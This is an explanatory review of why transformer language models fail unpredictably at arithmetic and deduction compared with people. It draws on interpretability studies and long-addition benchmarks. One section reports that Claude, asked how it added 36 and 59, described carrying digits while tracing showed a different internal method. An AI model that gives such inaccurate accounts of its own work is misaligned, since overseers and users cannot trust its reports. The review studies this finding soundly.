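# Brittleness of transformer reasoning compared with human deduction and arithmetic

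## What brittleness means, for models and for people

A transformer is a neural network that processes text in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every piece of the text use information from the pieces before it. Almost every current large language model is a transformer, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of these models now do mathematics at a professional level. A general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt in May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Other models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

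Models of the same kind also make mistakes in schoolwork. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models to add two whole numbers. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell well below 100% in every model that worked without outside software. More recent models do better on elementary questions, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that even the best do not answer these questions correctly every time.

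People learn to add before they learn to prove theorems. Bie and colleagues point out that arithmetic is part of the foundation for the rest of mathematics, and nobody expects a person who can prove a new theorem not to know how to add. If a model proves a new theorem but gets an addition wrong, there are two possible explanations. It may never have learned the rule for addition and instead use something else that usually gives the right digits, or it may have learned the rule but apply it unreliably. The final score alone cannot show which explanation is correct, and most experiments on the subject are attempts to find evidence that can.

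### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or short runs of digits. Different models divide text differently. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any remaining digits in a shorter last group, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. According to evidence collected by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 treats each digit as a separate token.

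A transformer produces each token by running the text so far through its network once, which is called a forward pass. The pass produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts another pass. Every pass uses the same fixed number of layers, so a hard question, such as the product of two ten-digit numbers, gets no more successive steps of computation per token than an easy one, such as 2 + 2.

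The sum 4738 + 3847 = 8585 shows why that can matter. GPT-5's tokenizer splits the answer so that the first token is 858. But 473 + 384 is only 857, and the missing 1 is carried from the last column, where 8 + 7 makes 15. A person adding on paper starts at the right, so they know the carry before they reach the left. A model that answers immediately must account for the carry in the pass that produces 858, before it has written anything about the last column.

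A chain of thought eases the constraint because the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer and every later pass can read them. The total amount of computation therefore grows with the length of the working. Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Models can also use tools, which hand part of the task to outside software. In the addition tests, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually computed the sum with a short Python script and did much better than the other models. It still made errors when it failed to use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

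A model's single pass corresponds roughly to mental arithmetic, its chain of thought to pencil and paper, and its tools to a calculator. The first match is the loosest, because a person adding 47 and 38 in her head can take two or three silent steps and go back to check them, while a single pass can do only as much of this as fits in its layers. The comparison with pencil and paper is also doubtful. People normally calculate with the marks they write down, but it is disputed how far a model's chain of thought amounts to reasoning at all, and Quanta Magazine describes the science as far from settled.

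### Deduction and validity

Arithmetic and deduction are both formal reasoning, which Song, Han and Goodman define in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) as the explicit manipulation of symbols by rules. To deduce is to draw a conclusion that must be true whenever the premises are, and an argument with such a conclusion is called valid. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave this example in 1988: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris.

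The argument works because both premises use the same relation, "slower than", which carries over from one pair to the next. If the order is reversed, so that Ferraris are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than turtles, it follows just as strictly that Ferraris are slower than turtles, even though both premises and the conclusion are false. Correct deduction doesn't depend on the subject matter, just as column addition doesn't depend on whether the digits count sheep or coins. People are less strict, and tend to accept or reject arguments according to whether they believe the conclusion (belief bias).

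### Four ways to disturb a sum

Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy when someone makes a task longer, rewords it, changes its content or repeats it, even though the same rule still solves it. For example, one could make any of these four changes to the problem 47 + 38.

| Change | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | What is 47 + 38? | 85 |
| Longer | What is 4738 + 3847? | 8585 |
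| Reworded | A shelf holds 47 books and a librarian adds 38. How many books does it hold now? | 85 |
| Different content | One spider has 47 legs and another has 38. How many legs do they have together? | 85 |
| Repeated | What is 47 + 38? (a hundred times over) | 85 each time |

Length is the hardest of these to interpret. Suppose a careful clerk gets 99 columns in 100 right and her slips are independent. She will finish a ten-column sum correctly about 90% of the time and a fifty-column sum about 60% of the time (0.99^50), even though she adds every column the same way. A fall in accuracy with length is brittleness by the definition above, but it does not show that the rule is missing. To determine that, one needs to know whether accuracy falls faster than independent slips predict, or whether the errors occur in places unrelated to the difficulty of the sum.

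Mentioning spiders adds no columns to the sum. If the answer now comes out as 16, which is right for two ordinary spiders, then knowledge about spiders has interfered with a calculation where it is irrelevant. The librarian problem is slightly more ambiguous, because the solver has to turn the story into a sum before adding, and the error may lie in the reading. Repeating a problem helps distinguish a model that cannot do the sum from one that does it unreliably. If 97 out of 100 answers are right, there is little doubt that the model has the ability, but users still can't rely on every answer.

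Song and colleagues make a related distinction between outright failure and performance that looks adequate but shifts under minor variations, which they treat as a robustness problem. They also attribute some failures to models lacking abilities that people have, and others to models reproducing human biases. So failing one of the four tests does not show that a model differs from people, because it may have failed as people do.

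### Knowing a rule and applying it

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Someone who forgets to bring down a digit in long division still knows how to divide. She can usually find the mistake when she checks and get the next division right.

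Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compare knowledge of a language with knowledge of addition. Both cover an unlimited number of cases, though a person can only ever work through finitely many. Their evidence is that people perform better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper. None of these teaches grammar or arithmetic, so they must help memory and attention, and people must have had the knowledge already. The same reasoning can be used to test models. If a chain of thought restores accuracy without further training, a lack of working space explains the earlier errors better than ignorance of the rule does. This result is only suggestive, because the model could also have learned the written version separately.

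They argued that a neural network has no expandable memory, because adding units changes the computation it performs, whereas a classical computer can be given more tape and keep its program. Chain of thought, which they could not have foreseen, complicates this argument because it works rather like tape. It can grow without changing the network, up to the limit of text that the model can read at once.

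Good performance can also mislead. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Psychologists who study people guard against both overestimating and underestimating competence. Millière and Rathkopf observe that language model researchers almost always use the distinction between performance and competence to explain away success, and hardly ever to excuse failure.

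It is not obvious where to look for competence in a model. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest looking in the probabilities the model assigns to strings of words, and treating its replies to questions as performance. The two can differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot reply in the format a psychological test requires, but may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions.

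"Performance error" can become an excuse for any failure unless it predicts something about the errors. Slips in applying a rule should be scattered, become rarer with more working space, and often disappear on a retry. Errors that recur on the same items and depend on the wording or subject matter suggest that the system is using something other than the rule.

### The standard that Fodor and Pylyshyn set

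In their 1988 paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. Transformers are distant descendants of those networks. Much of their case rested on the observation that human thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A traveller using a phrase book may learn to say only one of these sentences in a foreign language, because each page can be learned without the others, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other.

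They claimed the same for inference. A person who concludes that John went to the store from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store" will also conclude it from "John and Mary went to the store". They explained this by saying that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that reasoning works on the arrangement of the parts. Both inferences then use the same operation, so a mind that can make one can make the other. In the networks they were criticising, each thought was a node without parts. A designer could include both nodes or only one, and the theory permitted either. They accepted that a connectionist could build only networks with both, but they wanted a mechanism that guaranteed it.

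Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the attack assumed networks without structured representations, though connectionists had already tried many times to build structure in. Fodor and Pylyshyn already had an answer, which *Systematicity redux* sets out as a dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and a network that explains it by operating on structured symbols is no alternative to the classical theory. The argument was still going in 2014, when MIT Press published a volume on it, *The architecture of cognition*.

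Much of that dispute is about what counts as a theory of the mind, and a user who wants a correct sum can ignore it. But a way of reading test results has outlasted the dispute. A network that answers 95% of questions correctly but fails on rearrangements of questions it has just solved does not meet the standard. Although the point about single nodes does not carry over directly to transformers, which hold a separate representation for each token and combine them through attention, the demand on behaviour does, and it bears most directly on changes of wording and content. Fodor and Pylyshyn exempt length in a footnote, saying they would find it neither surprising nor interesting if a mind could manage a short inference but not a longer one of the same type.

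They offered no experiments for the human half of the claim, and thought it too plain to need any. That seems right about whether a person can think both thoughts about John and the girl. But belief bias is a reason to measure whether people draw the same inference equally well whatever it is about.

### What makes a comparison fair

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asked how to tell whether a difference in behaviour reflects a difference in underlying capacity or is superficial. Much depends on giving both sides the same conditions, starting with tools and time. The comparison is unfair if a person has paper while the model must answer in one pass, or if the model can write thousands of tokens of working while the person adds in her head.

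Differences in instructions and practice are easier to overlook. *Agentic Large Language Models*, citing work by Andrew Lampinen, reports that people in experiments commonly get an explanation, practice trials and attention checks, while the model gets only the question, with no examples. Hu and Frank (2024) found that a task's incidental demands can also hide an ability, and *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites their result among the standard pitfalls. For example, a model can add correctly and still be marked wrong for a formatting error, such as printing a space between the digits.

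Critics often assume the human score rather than measure it. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this might happen in tests of grammar, with networks having to be nearly perfect to earn credit for competence while people's mistakes are ignored. In arithmetic, it is very tempting to compare human competence ("people can add forty-digit numbers") with model performance ("the model got 60% right"). The remedy is to have people do the task and score their answers, and Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) propose methods for this in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*.

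Measured human scores are seldom perfect, even on easy material. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave three people 85 visual puzzles that need only looking and counting. They missed two, three and five, for an average score of 96.1%. Three people is a small sample, but that hardly matters here because the best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, solved only nine puzzles. The sample size would matter a great deal for a model that scored 95%, which would be about level with these three people but below an assumed human score of 100%.

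## How a model adds small numbers in a single pass

When a language model answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps, it computes the sum in a single forward pass. Several groups have recorded and altered the network's activity during such passes to work out how models add.

Besides attention, each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and becomes active if the total is high enough. Active neurons pass information to later layers. The model answers 95 if the layers together give 95 a higher score than any other token.

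### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Most neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute network that imitates them with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They then calculated which features contributed to the answer. To find out what each addition feature responds to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through the model and plotted which ones activated the feature.

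The trace split into two parallel paths. Features on the first responded to the rough size of the numbers. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. Features on the second responded only to last digits. One of them was active when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9, and it made answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two paths pointed to 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

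Lindsey and colleagues compare the "6 and 9" feature to an entry in a lookup table, and note that many people have memorised the same table for one-digit sums. The rest of the method is less familiar, since nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying the 1. That step is unnecessary because the estimate of the answer's size already places it in the nineties rather than the eighties.

A network needs intermediate steps like the lookup features because recognising a sum exactly takes more than one layer. Suppose a single neuron receives one contribution from each number and becomes active when their total passes a threshold. It cannot respond only to pairs that add up to 10. If it responds to 3 + 7 and to 4 + 6, the four contributions together come to more than twice the threshold. The pairs 3 + 6 and 4 + 7 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also pass the threshold,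 even though they add up to 9 and 11.

The "6 and 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one example, the model had to fill in the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 and 9" feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature takes part in the calculation and that the model has learned something more general than a list of sums in the form a + b.

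The extent of this sharing matters for brittleness because a model that used separate components for each way of writing a sum could easily get one version right and another wrong. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines sharing across sums written in symbols, text and code. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares the components used for arithmetic with those used for language. It relies partly on cross-task faithfulness, a measure of how well the components for one task support the model's behaviour on another. Counting shared components would not be enough, because two tasks can use the same component differently.

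The trace of 36 + 59 is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they saw only a fraction of what the model was doing.

### The model's account of its method

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how it computed 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before, with one path estimating the sum and the other computing the last digit.

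Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to calculate and to explain in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many explanations in its training text. It learned to calculate because doing so made its predictions more accurate, which didn't require it to be able to describe the calculation. The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped to produce it.

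People can also be wrong about how they think. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible cause rather than the real one. Still, someone who has just added two numbers on paper can point to the carried 1. A model that has answered in a single pass has no such record, so its description of the schoolbook method is poor evidence that it used that method.

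### Numbers on a helix

The trace of Claude does not establish how a model represents numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three smaller models whose inner workings anyone can inspect. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

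Inside a transformer, each token has a long list of values that the layers update (4,096 of them in GPT-J). Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at how this list changes as the number goes up from 0 to 99. Part of it grows steadily, while other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. Something that goes round in a circle while it climbs traces out a helix, like a spiral staircase. They wrote the representation of a number a as

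helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a table of coefficients that converts these nine values into the model's own long list.

Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial. On the dial with period 10, the hand for 36 points to 6 and the hand for 59 points to 9. To add the numbers, one turns the hand from 6 by another nine steps. It passes zero and stops at 5, the last digit of 95. On the dial with period 100, the hand moves from 36 to 95. The formula for such a turn is the school identity

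cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

with x = 2πa/T and y = 2πb/T for a dial with period T. A matching identity gives the sine.

The dial with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error changes the last digit. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the dial with period 10, but 5, 15 and 95 all share one position. Together the two dials give a rough size and an exact last digit, much like the two paths in Claude.

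A simpler method also seems too inaccurate to work. One part of GPT-J's representation of a number grows almost linearly with the number, so the model could in principle add by moving along that line. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added this way themselves, they got fewer than 20% of the sums with answers below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

To test whether the models use the helix, researchers gave a model a sum such as 12 + 59 and replaced its activity for 12 with the values the formula gives for 36. If the formula captures what the model needs, the score of 95, the answer to 36 + 59, should rise. In GPT-J, the score of the answer to the altered sum rose by 7.21 on average at the most effective layer. Inserting the model's real activity for the new number raised the score by 8.34, so the helix reproduced about 86% of that increase. Deleting the helix from the model's activity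 did about as much damage as deleting all the activity at that point.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J's 28 layers compute the sum. Attention copies information about both numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers. About 1% of the neurons are enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly, and replacing those neurons' inputs with simple periodic curves preserves about 75% of the performance.

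The rotation is the least certain step. The middle layers take in the helices of both numbers and output the helix of the sum, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that would produce it. The helix for the sum also fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, although Llama3.1-8B is by far the best of the three at addition. Its accuracy may therefore come partly from something else, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model probably uses a modified method.

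Of GPT-J's wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found an explanation in the model's final scores, which rise and fall with a period of 10. If the answer is 95, then 85 and 105 also get high scores. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low and why the model makes more mistakes when the numbers are large. Forgotten carries are a worse explanation for the answers that are 10 too low, because those mistakes were not more common in sums that need a carry.

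### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division on numbers short enough to be single tokens. In their view, the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each cover some of the cases, rather than a single procedure for arithmetic.

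The researchers first identified the circuit, the small set of components most responsible for the model's answers. To check it, they replaced the activity of every other component with its average over many arithmetic problems. In Llama3-8B, the circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance. They tested only problems the model already answered correctly, so the figure does not cover its mistakes. The figure measures whether they found the right components, not whether those components are heuristics.

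The problem 226 − 68 = 158 shows what Nikankin and colleagues mean by a heuristic. One neuron becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but many of them raise its score a little, so it ends up with the highest score. For each operation, they took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and matched 91% of them to at least one simple pattern, counting an overlap of just over 60% as a match.

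They then silenced all the neurons for one heuristic, which reduced accuracy on the problems it covers by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and did less damage to other problems. The model could still solve most of the affected problems because other heuristics supported the same answers. Silencing some neurons from each of several heuristics that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found the same result at every earlier stage of training they examined, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced some other method.

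In a comparison of 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong, but in total they gave the right answer less support. The gap was slight and the sample small, so weaker support is only a tentative explanation for the errors.

### Whether the accounts conflict

| Study | Models | Problems | How much the account explains |
|---|---|---|---|
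| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36 + 59 and related prompts | No overall figure; the method gave insight on about a quarter of prompts |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | In GPT-J, the helix kept about 86% of the first number's effect |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations on single-token numbers | In Llama3-8B, the circuit kept 96% of performance, and 91% of its top neurons matched a heuristic |

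Much of the apparent conflict is a difference in vocabulary. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as a curve with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues also accept that periodic features are one part of what they consider a more complex mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be one method among several.

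The rotation and heuristics accounts disagree about how the parts combine. Rotation is a single operation that works the same way for every pair of numbers, whereas the heuristics contribute to the answer separately and their contributions are added. Nobody has isolated the rotation inside one of these language models, so the evidence better supports a more cautious description, in which the models work out several partial facts about the answer at the same time and combine them. The trace of Claude, a commercial model, was produced with a different method and also fits this description.

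None of these models is recent, and none is a reasoning model. The results in the two papers on open models also depend on each number being a single token. A model that reads 36 as a 3 and a 6 must first combine the digits, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that such a model might work differently.

### How people recall arithmetic facts

Adults also answer many short problems without calculating. *Language does arithmetic* (Kraut and Pixner, 2022) describes the usual view in psychology that people store the multiplication table in memory as a network of connected facts. Thinking of 3 × 6 also activates neighbours such as 3 × 5 and 3 × 4. Even highly proficient adults make mistakes, and most of their wrong answers come from the table of one of the two numbers, such as 12 or 24 for 3 × 6. Problems with larger numbers are harder and take longer.

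Adults are more likely to accept 12 as the answer to 3 × 6 than 13, which is in neither the 3 nor the 6 times table. They are also more likely to accept 12 than 24, because 12 has the same tens digit as 18. Kraut and Pixner found similar effects in 46 third-grade children who chose between a right and a wrong answer. When the wrong answer had the right tens digit, whether it came from the table affected Italian-speaking children more than German-speaking ones. German puts the units first (23 is "three and twenty"), and Kraut and Pixner conclude that the German speakers pay less attention to the tens.

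Like people, GPT-J does worse with larger numbers, and its wrong answers are close to the right one in some respect. In addition, it usually gets the last digit right and the tens wrong, while the wrong answers that most tempt people in multiplication have the right tens digit. The comparison is loose because the operations differ. For sums like 27 + 16, people normally add the units and tens separately and carry between them. So people and models may both rely on a memorised table for single digits, but people then carry, while Claude combines the result with an estimate.

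### Whether partial rules can amount to addition

A model can add correctly even if it has only partial rules for addition. Suppose one process finds the last digit of a sum exactly and another estimates the whole sum with an error of less than 5. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only the correct sum can be that close to the estimate. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, because 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. Neither process can add by itself, but together they provably always give the correct sum, as column addition does.

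A pocket calculator adds reliably even though each of its logic gates responds to only a few bits and none can add two numbers, so it means little that no single neuron in the model adds. The calculator's designers connected the gates in a way that guarantees the right result for every input it can hold. Training a model does not guarantee this, and even Llama3.1-8B got about 200 of the 10,000 sums wrong.

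Most of GPT-J's wrong answers are off by exactly 10, so they probably come from its method. Occasional carelessness in following a rule would produce more scattered mistakes. Human mistakes with the multiplication table also have a pattern, and nobody takes them as proof that adults do not understand multiplication. But a person can check 3 × 6 by working out 6 + 6 + 6, while a model cannot make such a check once its single pass is over.

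These models therefore do seem to add, but by a method that works only within a certain range. The estimate must be off by less than 5, which is about 5% of the answer for 36 + 59 but only about 0.06% for 4738 + 3847. A looser estimate would leave some of the middle digits undetermined, and the model would need additional mechanisms to find them. Column addition does not have this problem, because each column needs only two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are.

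## Adding long numbers

A model can answer 36 + 59 with a single token, but a forty-digit answer takes many, and the model writes the leftmost digits first. Bie and colleagues tested each model on 10,000 sums, using 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They graded leniently, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that included the correct sum.

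At 20 digits, most of the six models that worked without tools already made a noticeable number of mistakes. Some models were more accurate at certain lengths than at shorter ones. Bie and colleagues tried other prompts, but none raised accuracy significantly.

Most of the mistakes would make sense to a teacher of column addition. In a misalignment, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the second number one place to the right gets 5,679,006. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 out of a column that adds to 9, or fails to carry out of a column that adds to 10. It might answer 39 for 10 + 19, or 20 for 11 + 19.

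| Model | Digits per token | Usual shift of the second number | Mistakes that fit either description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 3 places right | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 3 places right | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | Either direction | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 place right | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 1 place right | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 1 place right | 55.6% |

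Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum of the shifted numbers, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 answers. Only 543 of the roughly 18,000 wrong answers they could explain fitted both the carry and misalignment categories. Some of the others were runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

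### GPT-5's three-digit cycle

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when adding numbers whose digit count was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes, so a 60-digit number becomes 20 three-digit tokens, while a 61- or 62-digit number has an extra token with only one or two digits.

One possible reason is that the short token needs a different carry rule. Two three-digit tokens produce a carry when their sum reaches 1,000, but two one-digit tokens produce one at 10. A token's value also depends on how many digits follow it, which the model must work out. The token 123 stands for 123,000 in 123456 but 1,230,000 in 1234567.

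The rate of misalignments rose and fell with the same period of three in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also use three-digit tokens, but not in the models with single-digit tokens. The single-digit models tended to misalign numbers more often overall, so long tokens are not the underlying cause. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may even help, and that mixing them with short ones undoes some of the benefit. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse made GPT-4 more accurate by using separators to group digits from the right, as in 12,345,678.

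When a model's accuracy dips at 61 digits and recovers at 63, the cause is how software splits the text into tokens, which has nothing to do with the rule for addition. The difficulty of the sums cannot explain the pattern, because 61-digit numbers are barely harder to add than 60-digit numbers, and 63-digit numbers are harder than either.

### Carries at 9 and 10

A model that writes a sum from the left has to predict each carry. This is easy if the digits in the next column add up to 4, which never produces a carry, or to 15, which always does. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the column after that, and possibly on many more.

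The sum of 4,444,444 and 5,555,555 is 9,999,999, but if the first number is 4,444,445, the sum is 10,000,000. Adding 1 to the last digit changes every digit of the answer, including the one the model must write first. According to Bie and colleagues, Tanja Baeumel and others (2025) attributed close carry errors in smaller models to a failure to anticipate such chains of carries.

Close carries would also be a weak point for any method that relies on estimates. If a model uses the rough size of the remaining digits to judge whether they will produce a carry, a small error is most likely to change the result when a column totals 9 or 10. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives some support for this. It infers the carry the model used by assuming that the model added the column's own digits correctly, so a digit that is 1 too low means a dropped carry. In the model's internal activity, these carry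 errors lay close to the boundary between neighbouring digits, while other mistakes were scattered further away.

It is less clear whether models hold the carry as a separate quantity. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied sums of two, four and six digits in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Simple classifiers could predict the carry from the model's internal activity. Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the model from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, using 64 pairs of problems in which the change should affect only one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of cases, and another never did. The carry may be spread across the network in a form these methods miss, or the model may add in some other way.

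Written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton gave all three versions of the model chains of thought from three stages of training. Every version was most accurate when given chains from the last stage, which used reinforcement learning. Blocking the model's attention to statements about carries also disturbed its later predictions more than blocking attention to comparable random statements.

### The chance of finishing a long sum

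Let p be the probability of a mistake at a single close carry. The model gets it right with probability 1 − p. If mistakes are independent, it gets two right with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n of them with probability

(1 − p)^n

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 (from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0) and nine add up to 10 (from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1), so 19 pairs produce a close carry. If a 1 comes in from the right, the close carries come from the nine pairs that add up to 8 and the ten that add up to 9, which is also 19. A sum with 100 columns therefore contains about 19 close carries. The model gets all of them right about 83% of the time if p is 0.01 (0.99^19), and about 38% of the time if p is 0.05.

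To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They kept only the answers that were correct or contained a close carry error. They chose p for each model to match its overall error rate, so that match is not evidence for the formula. But if mistakes are independent, the probability of getting exactly i close carries right before the first mistake is p(1 − p)^i. The observed distribution of first mistakes was often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

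These errors resemble the slips of a careful person who knows how to add, except that they cluster in one kind of column. The formula also shows that even a low fixed error rate p makes a mistake almost certain in a long enough sum. Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue that models which write one token at a time cannot be reliable. His conclusion depends on p, which can be small enough to make failures rare at any length people need.

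In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a formula for the decline in accuracy fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek on ordinary addition but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The paper proposes that Pro uses different methods at different lengths. The formula fitted all three models when the prompt made them split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a prescribed procedure. The prompt avoided the word "addition" to discourage them from using methods they had already learned.

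### Training on short sums, testing on long ones

Researchers had been working on long addition well before these tests. They typically train a small transformer on short sums and then test it on longer ones. Success on the longer sums is called length generalisation. One way to improve it is to have the model write the answer backwards, so that it has already dealt with the columns that determine each carry. Another is to use Abacus embeddings, which Sean McLeish and colleagues introduced in 2024. These encode each digit's position within its number, which helps the model match digits in the same column.

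Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in 2023, arguing that transformers tend to generalise to longer problems when a short RASP-L program can solve the task. RASP-L is a small programming language of operations that transformers can perform easily. The remedies did not always work, as Yongchao Zhou and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*.

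An external memory can also help models add much longer numbers. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained models on worked sums of up to five digits. The working included commands to a memory tool that used pointers to keep track of places in the numbers. A Mamba model trained this way could add 1,000-digit numbers. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory. Malach and colleagues proved that without repeated use of an external memory, such a model must eventually fail as the answers get longer, however much working it writes.

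### Sums of up to 1,000 digits

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten newer or open-weight language models 220 problems on 31 October 2026. The problems were 20 sums at each of five lengths, from 10 to 1,000 digits, and 120 multiplications. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. These three models made mistakes only in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

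| Correct sums out of 20 | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
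| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

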